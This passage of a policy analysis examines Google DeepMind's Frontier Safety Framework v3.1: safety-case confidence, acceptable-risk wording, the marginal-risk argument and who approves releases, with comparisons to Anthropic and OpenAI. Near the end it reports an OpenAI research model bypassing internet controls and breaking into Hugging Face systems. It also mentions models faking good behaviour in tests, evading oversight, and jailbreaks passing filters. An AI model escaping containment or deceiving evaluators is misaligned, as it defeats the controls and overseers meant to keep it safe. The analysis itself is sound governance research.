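Although the example uses a formula, much of its evidence is expert judgement. Experts decide whether the requests are representative, whether other routes to harm exist, how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. Too much caution can also make evaluations raise repeated false alarms, which burden the developer needlessly.

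The method works best where an attacker needs many answers over several weeks, and some of the example's evidence concerns novices trying to develop pathogens. Cyber attacks are harder to cover because they can take many forms and no set of requests represents them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses, reasoning that a user who cannot jailbreak the model for these tasks will not manage to do so for the others. They leave open how to handle harm that needs only a few requests or happens within days. Google has a single procedure for all its misuse CCLs, but a good safety case for the cyber CCL might look quite different from one for the CBRN CCL.

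The developer also has to assume that the assistant behaves in the tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues support this assumption partly by observing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. They made that observation in May 2025 about the models of the time, so a developer would need new evidence for each new model.

### How much confidence an argument deserves

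A safety case can be convincing at every step and still leave considerable doubt about its conclusion. Suppose the top claim depends on five independent premises and a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each. The probability that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, so the argument has a nearly one in four chance of failing. The example by Clymer and colleagues has well over five premises.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this calculation for a small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This would require monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within five more, and the model to go offline within another. Those three claims and four side-claims about the reasoning made seven components.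 To be 95 per cent confident of the whole, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3 per cent confident of each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about future events, and a complete safety case would contain many more components.

These figures depend on how the premises are related. If the five premises in the first calculation are not independent, the probability that all of them hold can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95. It is higher when they tend to be true together, for instance because the same competent team handles both monitoring and shutting the model down. Backup safeguards, however, are less reliable when they tend to fail together. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but they will miss more if the same jailbreak can get past both.

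Barrett and colleagues point out that multiplying probabilities also penalizes thoroughness. A developer who states ten assumptions gets a lower figure than one who makes the same argument but leaves five of them unstated. They conclude that the numbers are hard to establish, but that working them out improves the case by showing which doubts matter most and which to investigate first. They also recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws, since a developer's own staff tend to look for confirmation.

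Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), a team from outside Google DeepMind, assessed how well the evidence supported the company's published inability case about scheming. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they considered putting numbers on the evidence but instead reported grades such as "moderate" and "weak", because the numerical estimates were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The test results gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model behaved on the tests, but only weak support to broader claims about what it could do in real use. Google DeepMind had not supplied an estimate of its own confidence.

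The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a real deployment decision, although it was unclear whether Google had used it for one. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. They also argued that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance when the stakes are high. That applies to safeguards arguments too, since red-teaming is a behavioural test. Version 3.1 does not require Google's staff to tell reviewers how confident they are in a safety case or which part they consider weakest.

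### Is the science ready?

A more basic objection is that the science of AI evaluation is too young to support arguments of this kind, so a structured document could make guesswork look like engineering. Specialists disagree about how much precision is possible. Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words because they believed that nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and that a number would suggest rigour that did not exist. Clymer and colleagues built their example around a numerical limit and argued that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Google DeepMind describes the science of AI risk assessment as still developing.

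Buhl and colleagues accept much of the objection. In 2024 they judged that the methods for inability arguments were flawed and that there were no well-established methods for supporting a safeguards argument. Users had easily circumvented the safeguards of the time. But they still conclude that developers should write safety cases now, because doing so will improve the methods, and that decision-makers should not rely on these cases until the methods are more robust. In their view, a developer that cannot make an adequate case for a dangerous model has a reason to hold back the model rather than to give up safety cases.

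This reply is convincing as long as reviewers actually reject weak cases. It only partly fits Google's procedure, because Google already requires an accepted safety case before release, which is the kind of reliance Buhl and colleagues advised against for now. Still, the requirement adds a check on models that Google might otherwise release on a less explicit judgement. The danger is that reviewers lower their standard to what current methods can show and accept an argument only because it is the best available.

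Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue instead that AI researchers have reduced the safety case to a justification that the developer writes when the system is finished. They say aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not merely because the engines passed their tests. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

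Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in the criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks from the start of development. Google partly does this by developing the safeguards and the safety case together. But the work need not start until a model has reached a CCL, and by then the developers have made many of the decisions that they have in mind, such as whether to leave dangerous biological material out of the training data.

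## How much risk is acceptable

Google's staff write a safety case to show that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so the strictness of the procedure depends on what the reviewers take "acceptable" to mean. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, the safeguards pass if the evidence suggests that any "increase in likelihood of harm" caused by the planned release "has been reduced to an acceptable level". The same test applies to misuse and ML R&D, and covers every CCL and TCL that the model has reached.

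The test concerns an increase in likelihood, so harm that would happen without the release does not count against the release. On a literal reading, a release that made attacks deadlier but no more frequent would pass, although the reviewers may also consider the consequences of misuse. The test is also circular, because the remaining risk is acceptable if the added risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind does not define how much added risk is acceptable.

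The glossary gives one hint, describing the acceptable levels of residual risk "as determined by the T/CCLs as relevant". This could mean that safeguards must make a model at a CCL no more dangerous than an unprotected model just below that level. Google already accepts the risk from the unprotected model, so the standard would be consistent and fairly definite. But Google DeepMind does not state this standard explicitly, and nothing requires the reviewers to apply it.

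### How the wording changed

| Version | What the safety case must show about severe risks | When the safeguards are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | They are "minimised to an appropriate level" | The governance body finds the case "adequate" |
| 3.0 | They are "reduced to an appropriate level" | The increase in likelihood of severe harm is at an acceptable level |
| 3.1 | They are "reduced to an acceptable level" | The increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed deployment is at an acceptable level |

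A footnote to version 2.0 used the phrase "minimised to an appropriate level". This was ambiguous, because to minimise a risk normally means to make it as small as possible, and a company can't do that and also stop at an appropriate level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a milder rule used in several industries, where companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has used "reduced" instead of "minimised", and it has no stated duty to reduce a risk further once the risk is acceptable.

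Version 2.0 had no test of adequacy. Google DeepMind introduced one in version 3.0 and revised it in version 3.1. The revision dropped the word "severe", presumably because the test now also covers TCLs, which concern significant harm. It also added the reference to the proposed deployment, so the reviewers judge a particular release rather than the model in general.

A less conspicuous change makes the standard more binding. In version 3.0, Google would accept the risk of a model at a CCL "if, for example", the deployment mitigations had brought the risk down far enough and the weights were secure. Read literally, these were only examples, so Google could have accepted a model on grounds it had never published. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind deleted "for example" and turned both points into conditions. This is probably the most useful tightening in the text, because an outsider can now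 point to a specific condition if Google fails to meet it. But the first condition still depends on Google's own assessment, "based on considerations such as" those in an open list.

Google DeepMind also weakened a claim about the procedure as a whole. In version 3.0, it believed that it could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk. In version 3.1, it removed the word "reliably". The company's summary of changes doesn't mention this deletion or the deletion of "for example". The shorter claim is easier to defend, since Google has published no record from which anyone could judge reliability.

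### What the reviewers may weigh

Google DeepMind lists factors that an assessment "could take into account", but it doesn't require any of them or assign them weights. For ML R&D, this is slightly looser than in version 3.0, where the safety case was to be written "taking into account factors such as" those listed.

| Factor | Misuse | ML R&D and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of mitigations | Whether attackers can get around them | Whether attackers or the model itself can get around them |
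| Likelihood and consequences | Misuse, later gains in capability, failure of the mitigations | The same, and misaligned behaviour |
| Scope of the deployment | Small and private, or large and public | The same |
| Other publicly available models | Their capabilities and mitigations | Not listed |
| Past events | How often they have happened and how severe they were | The same, and the model's own propensities |

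Google DeepMind's example for misuse judges the effectiveness of safeguards by both the model's refusal rate and its resistance to jailbreaks, since a high refusal rate alone proves little. For Gemini 4 Argon, the company evaluated the safeguards' coverage and robustness separately. The example has improved since version 3.0, in which tests might show that the risk was "substantially lower" than that of an unprotected model at the CCL. A 90 per cent cut in a very large risk can still leave a large one. In version 3.1, tests might show that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards, which describes the outcome and not only the reduction in risk.

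**Likelihood and consequences.** This factor includes the possibility that, after approval, the model may become more capable or someone may circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for much the same uncertainties, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The estimated risk must be far enough below the limit to allow for errors in the estimate. Google DeepMind lets its reviewers consider the uncertainties but does not require a margin. Its "safety buffer" helps staff notice in time that a model is nearing a CCL, but does not affect how much risk may remain afterwards.

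A small private release gives fewer people the chance to misuse a model, and Google knows who they are. Google limited Argon's release this way when it initially withheld the model from the public, Digital Journal reported.

If another company's model is at the same threshold and has less effective safeguards, Google's release is less likely to increase the risk materially. This example specifies a "non-Google" model, so it does not cover justifying a new release by the weaker safeguards on Google's own earlier models.

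If data on past incidents suggest that people rarely attempt this kind of misuse, the safeguards can be weaker. This is reasonable for common offences, but severe attacks are rare, so a short period without one is weak evidence of a low rate. If attacks occur at random at a constant rate, three years without one is still consistent with a true rate of about one a year, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

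For ML R&D and misalignment, the danger may come from the model itself, so what it tends to do matters as well as what it can do. A model that could evade oversight but almost never tries to needs weaker safeguards than one that often tries. Google's staff have to infer how often a model tries from its behaviour in tests and use, and the inference is less reliable if that behaviour is unrepresentative.

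Google DeepMind does not explain why the comparison with other models is missing here, but there is a good reason for the omission. A terrorist who already has one helpful model may gain little from a second, but a second misaligned model is an additional source of danger. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss-of-control event. Adding a second such model roughly doubles the chance, and if both escaped they might make each other more dangerous.

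However, the list is not exhaustive, so Google DeepMind can still make the comparison. It also keeps the comparison for security. Under version 3.1, it may lower the recommended security level for a model, including one at an ML R&D CCL, if similar public models have weaker security.

### Proportionality in place of a number

Google DeepMind calls proportionality central to deciding whether a mitigation has reduced the risk enough. It says a mitigation should be proportionate to the expected impact of the model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It names no probability, death toll or amount of damage above which a risk is unacceptable.

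The uncontroversial part is that more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The mention of innovation means that a safeguard's drawbacks can also count against it. Google DeepMind openly applies this reasoning to security, arguing that levels above 2+ for the cyber CCL would hold back innovation to a degree that is probably not warranted. It publishes no comparable judgement for deployment mitigations, so an outsider cannot tell how the company weighs a delayed launch, or a filter that frustrates legitimate biologists, against a small chance of mass casualties.

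Google can measure its own costs fairly well, while the harm is uncertain and falls mostly on other people. That makes it easy to give the costs too much weight. Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, where many harms are hard to quantify.

Under the confusing wording of versions 3.0 and 3.1, the process should bring the risk of severe harm to a level "proportionate to the risk". Taken literally, this would allow more remaining risk for a more dangerous model. Google DeepMind presumably means that the safeguards should be proportionate to the risk.

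### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the factors interact. All of its numbers are invented. Let the expected number of attacks per year that a model makes possible be

N × s × h

where *N* is the number of people a year who try to use the model for an attack, *s* the share who get past the safeguards, and *h* the chance that someone with access then carries out an attack they could not have managed otherwise. The formula resembles FAIR, a method for estimating cyber risk that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe. FAIR also includes the size of the loss, which is left out here by treating all attacks as equally bad.

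Suppose that 200 people try to get help with an attack each year, and that help leads to an attack in 1 per cent of cases. Without safeguards, all 200 get help, which leads to 200 × 0.01 = 2 attacks a year. If safeguards stop 95 per cent of them, ten people still get help, which leads to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 attacks a year, or one attack in ten years.

Now suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model whose safeguards let 90 per cent of attackers through. Assume also that everyone tries both models, and that failing with one does not affect the chance of success with the other. The rival's model alone leads to 1.8 attacks a year.

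| Google's release | Attacks a year without it | Attacks a year with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, no rival | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards, no rival | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No safeguards, weakly protected rival | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Safeguards, weakly protected rival | 1.8 | 1.81 | 0.01 |

If the reviewers accepted an increase of up to 0.25 attacks a year, Google would have to protect its model when there was no rival. Once the rival's model was available, Google could release its own without any safeguards and still pass. The world would then face two attacks a year, as many as if Google had released a model without safeguards when there was no rival, which the reviewers would have rejected.

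The result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers switch freely between models. If half of them would use only Google's model, perhaps because it is the one they know, the unprotected release adds 1.1 attacks a year instead of 0.2 and clearly fails.

How the reviewers express the increase also matters, and Google DeepMind does not specify this. An extra 0.2 attacks on top of 1.8 is a rise of 11 per cent, which sounds modest. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute figures, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

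### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible. Google DeepMind makes the argument in a parenthesis, reasoning that if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, the marginal risk of its own deployment is probably low. The idea is widespread. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models, by Williams and colleagues' count. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

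1. The reviewers should judge a release by the difference it makes, not by the total risk.
2. A publicly available rival model can give attackers at least as much help.
3. The rival's safeguards are weaker.
4. Attackers know about the rival's model and can switch to it easily.
5. Attackers gain nothing from using both models together.
6. The rival's model will remain available in its present form.

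If all six hold, the release adds little risk, and strict safeguards on it would prevent little harm. The argument is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open releases, which add minimal net risk if they only replicate capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

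That is a problem for the second premise. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had established whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores from tests that are not comparable with its own. The third premise is even harder to check from outside because companies keep some safeguards confidential. Williams and colleagues add that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others.

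They call the fourth premise questionable and the fifth unlikely to hold. An attacker may not know which model is the most permissive, and may try a famous one first. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together than either is alone. The sixth premise, which is not on their list, fails if the rival patches its model the following month. Google would then have the weakest safeguards on the market, having approved its model on the assumption that the rival's were weaker.

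The argument also suits some misuse risks better than others. It fits a terrorist looking for instructions, who needs only one source. It fits harmful manipulation less well if a model manipulates its own users, because Google's users are no safer when a rival's model is also manipulative, and each additional manipulative model exposes more people.

Other companies have attached conditions to the argument. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it had rigorously confirmed the situation, judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and publicly acknowledged the change. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's example in the list of factors describes a case in which Google's model is better protected than the rival's, but the example is an illustration, not a commitment. Version 3.1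 does not require Google to tell the public when a rival's weakness has influenced an approval.

The first premise is a moral one, and better measurement cannot settle it. In *marginal risk is bs*, a writer for the newsletter The Real AI rejects it with the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic every month. The writer argues that this risk would not become acceptable if another laboratory were equally careless. Similarly, Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Microsoft's framework for making the company's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

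### Three companies that point to each other

Using the invented figures above, suppose that companies A, B and C release equally capable models without safeguards. Any one of these models gives all 200 attackers the help they need and leads to two attacks a year, so the other two add none. A can truthfully argue that its release adds no attacks as long as B and C are on the market, and B and C can argue the same about theirs. All three companies pass the test, but there are two attacks a year that would not happen if all three had not released their models.

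Williams and colleagues discuss a legal parallel in which a worker is employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped cause.

Google DeepMind's wording offers some protection against this circle because it refers to publicly available models, so Google cannot point to a release that it only expects from a competitor. Koessler and colleagues warn about this kind of anticipation, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Under Google's wording, the first company to release, A, cannot use a competitor's model as an excuse. But a single reckless or mistaken release by A gives the second company, B, that excuse. Once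 B and C have followed, even A can claim that restoring its safeguards would prevent nothing.

Risk can also accumulate even if no company is reckless. If each release may add up to 0.25 attacks a year, eight successive releases that each add 0.24 would all pass, adding 1.92 attacks a year in total. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

The choice of baseline affects whether a review detects risk that builds up across releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Google DeepMind uses both. It defines its critical capability levels for misuse against a world without generative AI, so rivals' releases cannot exempt a model from review. The review itself allows comparison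 with models already available, and that baseline rises with every release. Version 3.1 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework sets no limit on total risk. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member asks for more detail on how the company will assess and communicate the overall level of risk from its models.

A serious reply from defenders of the marginal view is that a company that refuses alone may prevent very little. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* supports this with a deliberately simplified calculation. It assumes that three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone and a 10 per cent chance of making theirs safe, and that the first such system determines the outcome. The probability that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and the probability of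 catastrophe is nine tenths of that, or 89.28 per cent. If one developer drops out, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 86.4 per cent. The post's writer had suggested that one developer's share would be between a third and a tenth of the total risk, and conceded that this was too simple.

The reply is correct about what one company achieves directly. In the three-company example, A prevents no attacks by withdrawing while B and C carry on. But the commenter grants that the calculation leaves out coordination and how each additional developer affects whether the others keep to an agreement. A rule for approving releases has to work when many companies use it. If A, B and C each kept safeguards that stop 95 per cent of attackers, regardless of the others' weaknesses, there would be about 0.29 attacks a year instead of two, assuming that a jailbreak for one model does not help with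 the others.

The reply overlooks that Google's reviewers can usually approve a release with safeguards on, rather than having to choose between an unprotected release and none. This costs far less than staying out of the market, and it gives competitors no excuse to weaken their own safeguards. Google DeepMind's caveat that its mitigations depend on similar protection elsewhere is a reason to seek common standards, but a poor reason for Google to follow a rival in lowering its own. An honest estimate of the risk should include a rival's weak safeguards, but Google should not use them to justify requiring less protection of its own model unless it can support every factual premise of that argument and is willing to disclose the decision.

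### Should Google name a number?

Regulators of nuclear plants and some other hazardous industries set numerical limits on risk, and Google could do the same. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold and define it by the likelihood and severity of harm. A CCL is a capability threshold, which does not directly measure how likely harm is.

Every approval accepts some risk, whether or not anyone states how much. If no one does, reviewers under pressure to launch can persuade themselves that whatever risk remains is acceptable. A numerical limit fixed in advance makes this harder, because someone would have to change it openly. Koessler and colleagues add that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company treat cyber and biological risks consistently. At present, nothing shows whether Google's reviewers accept ten times as much risk in one area as in another.

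The first objection to a risk limit concerns the quality of the estimates, because a limit is useful only if the company can tell whether a model exceeds it. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can list and bound the ways a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this does not hold for general-purpose AI, and they find no consensus on the state of the art in modelling its risks.

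In the invented example, suppose the experts are unsure of each input and estimate that there will be 50 to 800 attempts, that 2 to 12 per cent will get through, and that the chance of an attack is 0.3 to 3 per cent. The protected model, with no rival, would then lead to between 0.003 and 2.88 attacks a year. These extremes require all three estimates to err in the same direction, but a limit of 0.25 lies well inside the range. A company that wanted to launch could choose slightly lower inputs, each defensible, and report that it had met the limit.

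Choosing the limit is difficult too. Someone has to decide how to value lives, including those of future generations, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. They also have to choose the period the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues observe that a limit on harm within twelve months would fit the business year but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

These objections show that a number should not decide a release by itself. They are a weaker argument against having any number, because the risk is just as uncertain when reviewers call it "acceptable", and the uncertainty is harder to see. Reviewers also cannot avoid value judgements, and Google's reviewers already make them in private.

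Koessler and colleagues propose that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. Companies would mainly use them to set capability thresholds, so that a CCL marks the point at which the estimated risk becomes too high without safeguards. A company could also apply risk thresholds directly by committing to a fixed response if an estimate exceeds the limit, such as notifying the board or a regulator, or commissioning further outside tests. To make it harder to produce a convenient estimate, the company could ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result.

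Google could give its reviewers a risk range instead of a single figure without changing its present procedure. If the upper end of the range exceeded the limit, Google would add safeguards or scrutiny. If the company considers even a range too precise, it could set a verbal threshold that pairs a word such as "unlikely" with a defined severity of harm. Google would still have to define "severe", which it has not yet done.

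## Who reviews and approves

None of the four versions of Google DeepMind's framework names the people who decide whether a safety case is good enough. Version 3.1 assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", a term missing from its glossary. Outsiders have to infer who that might be from an older rule about a different decision, a single paragraph on governance, and a report Google wrote for an international organization.

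### Response plans and safety cases

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of bodies that would approve response plans, which staff draw up when a model crosses an alert threshold. These were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Safety cases went to "the appropriate corporate governance body", which the framework did not name.

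Approving a safety case is a more important decision than approving a response plan, because only safety case approval clears a model at a CCL for release. One of the three councils may well have been responsible for both, since Google DeepMind used almost the same phrase for both approvers, but it never confirmed this. It did not commit to any of the councils even for response plans, because it introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or".

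The names disappeared in version 3.0, and Google DeepMind did not bring them back in version 3.1.

| Decision | Approver in version 2.0 | Approver in version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Response plan after an alert threshold | Governance bodies "such as" the three councils | None stated |
| Whether a model has reached a CCL | None stated | None stated |
| Safety case for a model at a CCL | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" |
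| Whether the weights are secure enough | None stated | None stated |
| How well Google follows the framework | AGI Safety Council, periodically | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies", at least once a year |

Version 3.1 does not require staff who move an alert threshold under a response plan to get anyone else's agreement. The approver receives a safety case only after somebody else has concluded that the model is at a CCL. Google DeepMind names no decision-maker beyond "we" for that conclusion or for the judgement that the weights are secure enough.

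"Function" is vaguer than "body" and could mean a committee, a department or one executive. "Appropriate" suggests that the approver may vary with the release, so that a test with a few trusted partners might need a less senior approver than a public launch. That would be sensible, but Google has not explained whether it works this way. It is also unclear whether the approver sits at Google DeepMind or at its parent company. Two of the three councils belonged to Google DeepMind, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI staff member, points out that the company now refers to itself in the framework as "Google".

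### Launch reviews at Google

The fullest public description of a launch review is in Google (2025), a report to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that monitors how AI developers apply a G7 code of conduct. Google applies its policies through launch requirements, leadership reviews and further requirements after launch. During development, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which the company calls Google DeepMind's governance body, reviews the first ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities and gives feedback. Later it reviews the model's results in "assurance evaluations", and its "decisions inform releases".

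This makes the council the most likely approver of safety cases. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind used the same term, assurance evaluations, for the tests that support a safety case, so the council already handles similar evidence. But Google was describing the review of its models in general, and it said only that the council's decisions "inform" a release. The council may make the final decision, or it may advise an executive who does.

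The council's two roles are also in some tension. Reviewers who have guided a model's safety work for months have a stake in finding that it succeeded. But they can also point out problems while the developers still have time to fix them. Feakins and colleagues, who object to safety cases written at the end, would presumably welcome that.

Google also gives its governance groups the results of outside tests. For Gemini 1.5, external groups, including a government body, designed their own methods, and some worked on the tests full-time. The reviewers therefore see some evidence that the model's developers did not produce. Google also publishes part of the evidence in its model cards.

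Google DeepMind added one paragraph about its governance structure in version 3.1. The paragraph describes the structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation procedures, but doesn't specify the order of the reviews or whether all the reviewers must agree to a release.

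### What Google leaves open

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, calls this paragraph thin. The paragraph leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google does not appear to have replied publicly, and it issued version 3.1 without a press release. The closest thing to a defence is the paragraph's statement that the responsibilities are clear to people inside the company.

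Even that list omits who writes the safety case. Google DeepMind's staff improve and assess the safeguards in repeated rounds, which suggests that the same people do both, or at least work closely together. They know the safeguards best, but if they also write the safety case, they would be judging their own work in the main document that the reviewers read.

The governance function can block the release of a model at a CCL, because the model can't go out until the function accepts its risk. At this first level, the power to block a launch is clearer than critics acknowledge. But Google has not disclosed whether a more senior executive can overrule the function, or whether anyone else, such as the head of security, has a veto.

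If reviewers find the safety case for the cyber CCL too weak after the product team has announced a launch date, the dispute would presumably go to someone more senior. The term "escalation procedures" could mean escalation to someone who is also responsible for the product's commercial success, which favours the launch, or to someone who can only add conditions or order a delay, which favours caution.

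Google DeepMind does not require the reviewers to work outside the product teams, and it has no published rule that keeps their pay or promotion independent of launches. The reviewers may be quite separate in practice, but outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to.

At least once a year, Google assesses how well it has followed the framework, drawing partly on a "record of adherence to the framework", which suggests that it keeps records. Corporate governance bodies then review the assessment. They could be the same bodies that approved the safety cases, in which case they would be checking their own decisions. Google does not promise in the framework to publish the record, the assessment or the reasons for an approval.

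Other developers are more specific, according to METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has given the final decision to the chief scientist. Naver, in South Korea, leaves it to the board or the board's risk committee. G42, in Abu Dhabi, lists the four officers who sit on its governance board. The only rule METR quotes from Google DeepMind's framework (then version 3.0) under the heading of accountability is the promise to inform governments about certain risks.

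### Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR surveyed, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decisions. The officer is a staff member whose main job is to make sure the company carries out the policy. Staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, the closest equivalent to Google's safety case. Other internal teams looked for weaknesses in both reports. About once a year, Anthropic would also hire outsiders to check that it had followed this procedure. They would not judge outcomes, so they would not object to a poor decision.

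According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic has since committed to publishing Risk Reports on the overall risk from its models and to seeking external review of those reports under certain conditions. The analysis recommends that Google do something similar. Such a review can embarrass a company that has made a poor case, but it does not let the reviewer block a release.

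OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out three levels of review. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. This process is much clearer than Google's rule, which makes it easier to tell who is responsible if a decision turns out badly. It is not obviously stricter, because the executives who can reject the group's advice are also responsible for the company's revenue.

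In May, OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach. In July, one of its research models bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August, OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

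Google requires a safety case only for deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star".

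OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, combines safety cases with a series of reviews. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards to move to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

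The reviewers look for different things at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. Before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, OpenAI must test its alignment and how easily staff can monitor it. For public release, OpenAI adds more safety tests, and for its most capable models it also brings in third parties.

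Google does not require a safety case before employees use a model at its cyber CCL, whereas OpenAI reviews frontier models before internal deployment, whatever kind of danger they pose. Google's reviewers would therefore see many of these models later, or not at all. There is some doubt about who makes the decisions at OpenAI, since 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine them at each stage, not that it always does. Under OpenAI's published rules, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree about publishing it.

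| | Google (version 3.1) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision | An unnamed governance function | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| How staff can object | Escalation procedures, without details | Anonymous report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | A formal policy for raising concerns |
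| Role of outsiders | Experts "as needed" | External review of Risk Reports under certain conditions | Third-party tests, and assessors working inside the company |
| Published reasons | No commitment in the framework | Summaries of the reports (version 2.2), and now Risk Reports | The reasoning behind major deployments |

The assessors in OpenAI's column are new. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

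### Telling governments, and what the law requires

If a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities where this will make frontier AI safer. Subject to confidentiality, this may include the model's characteristics, evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk.

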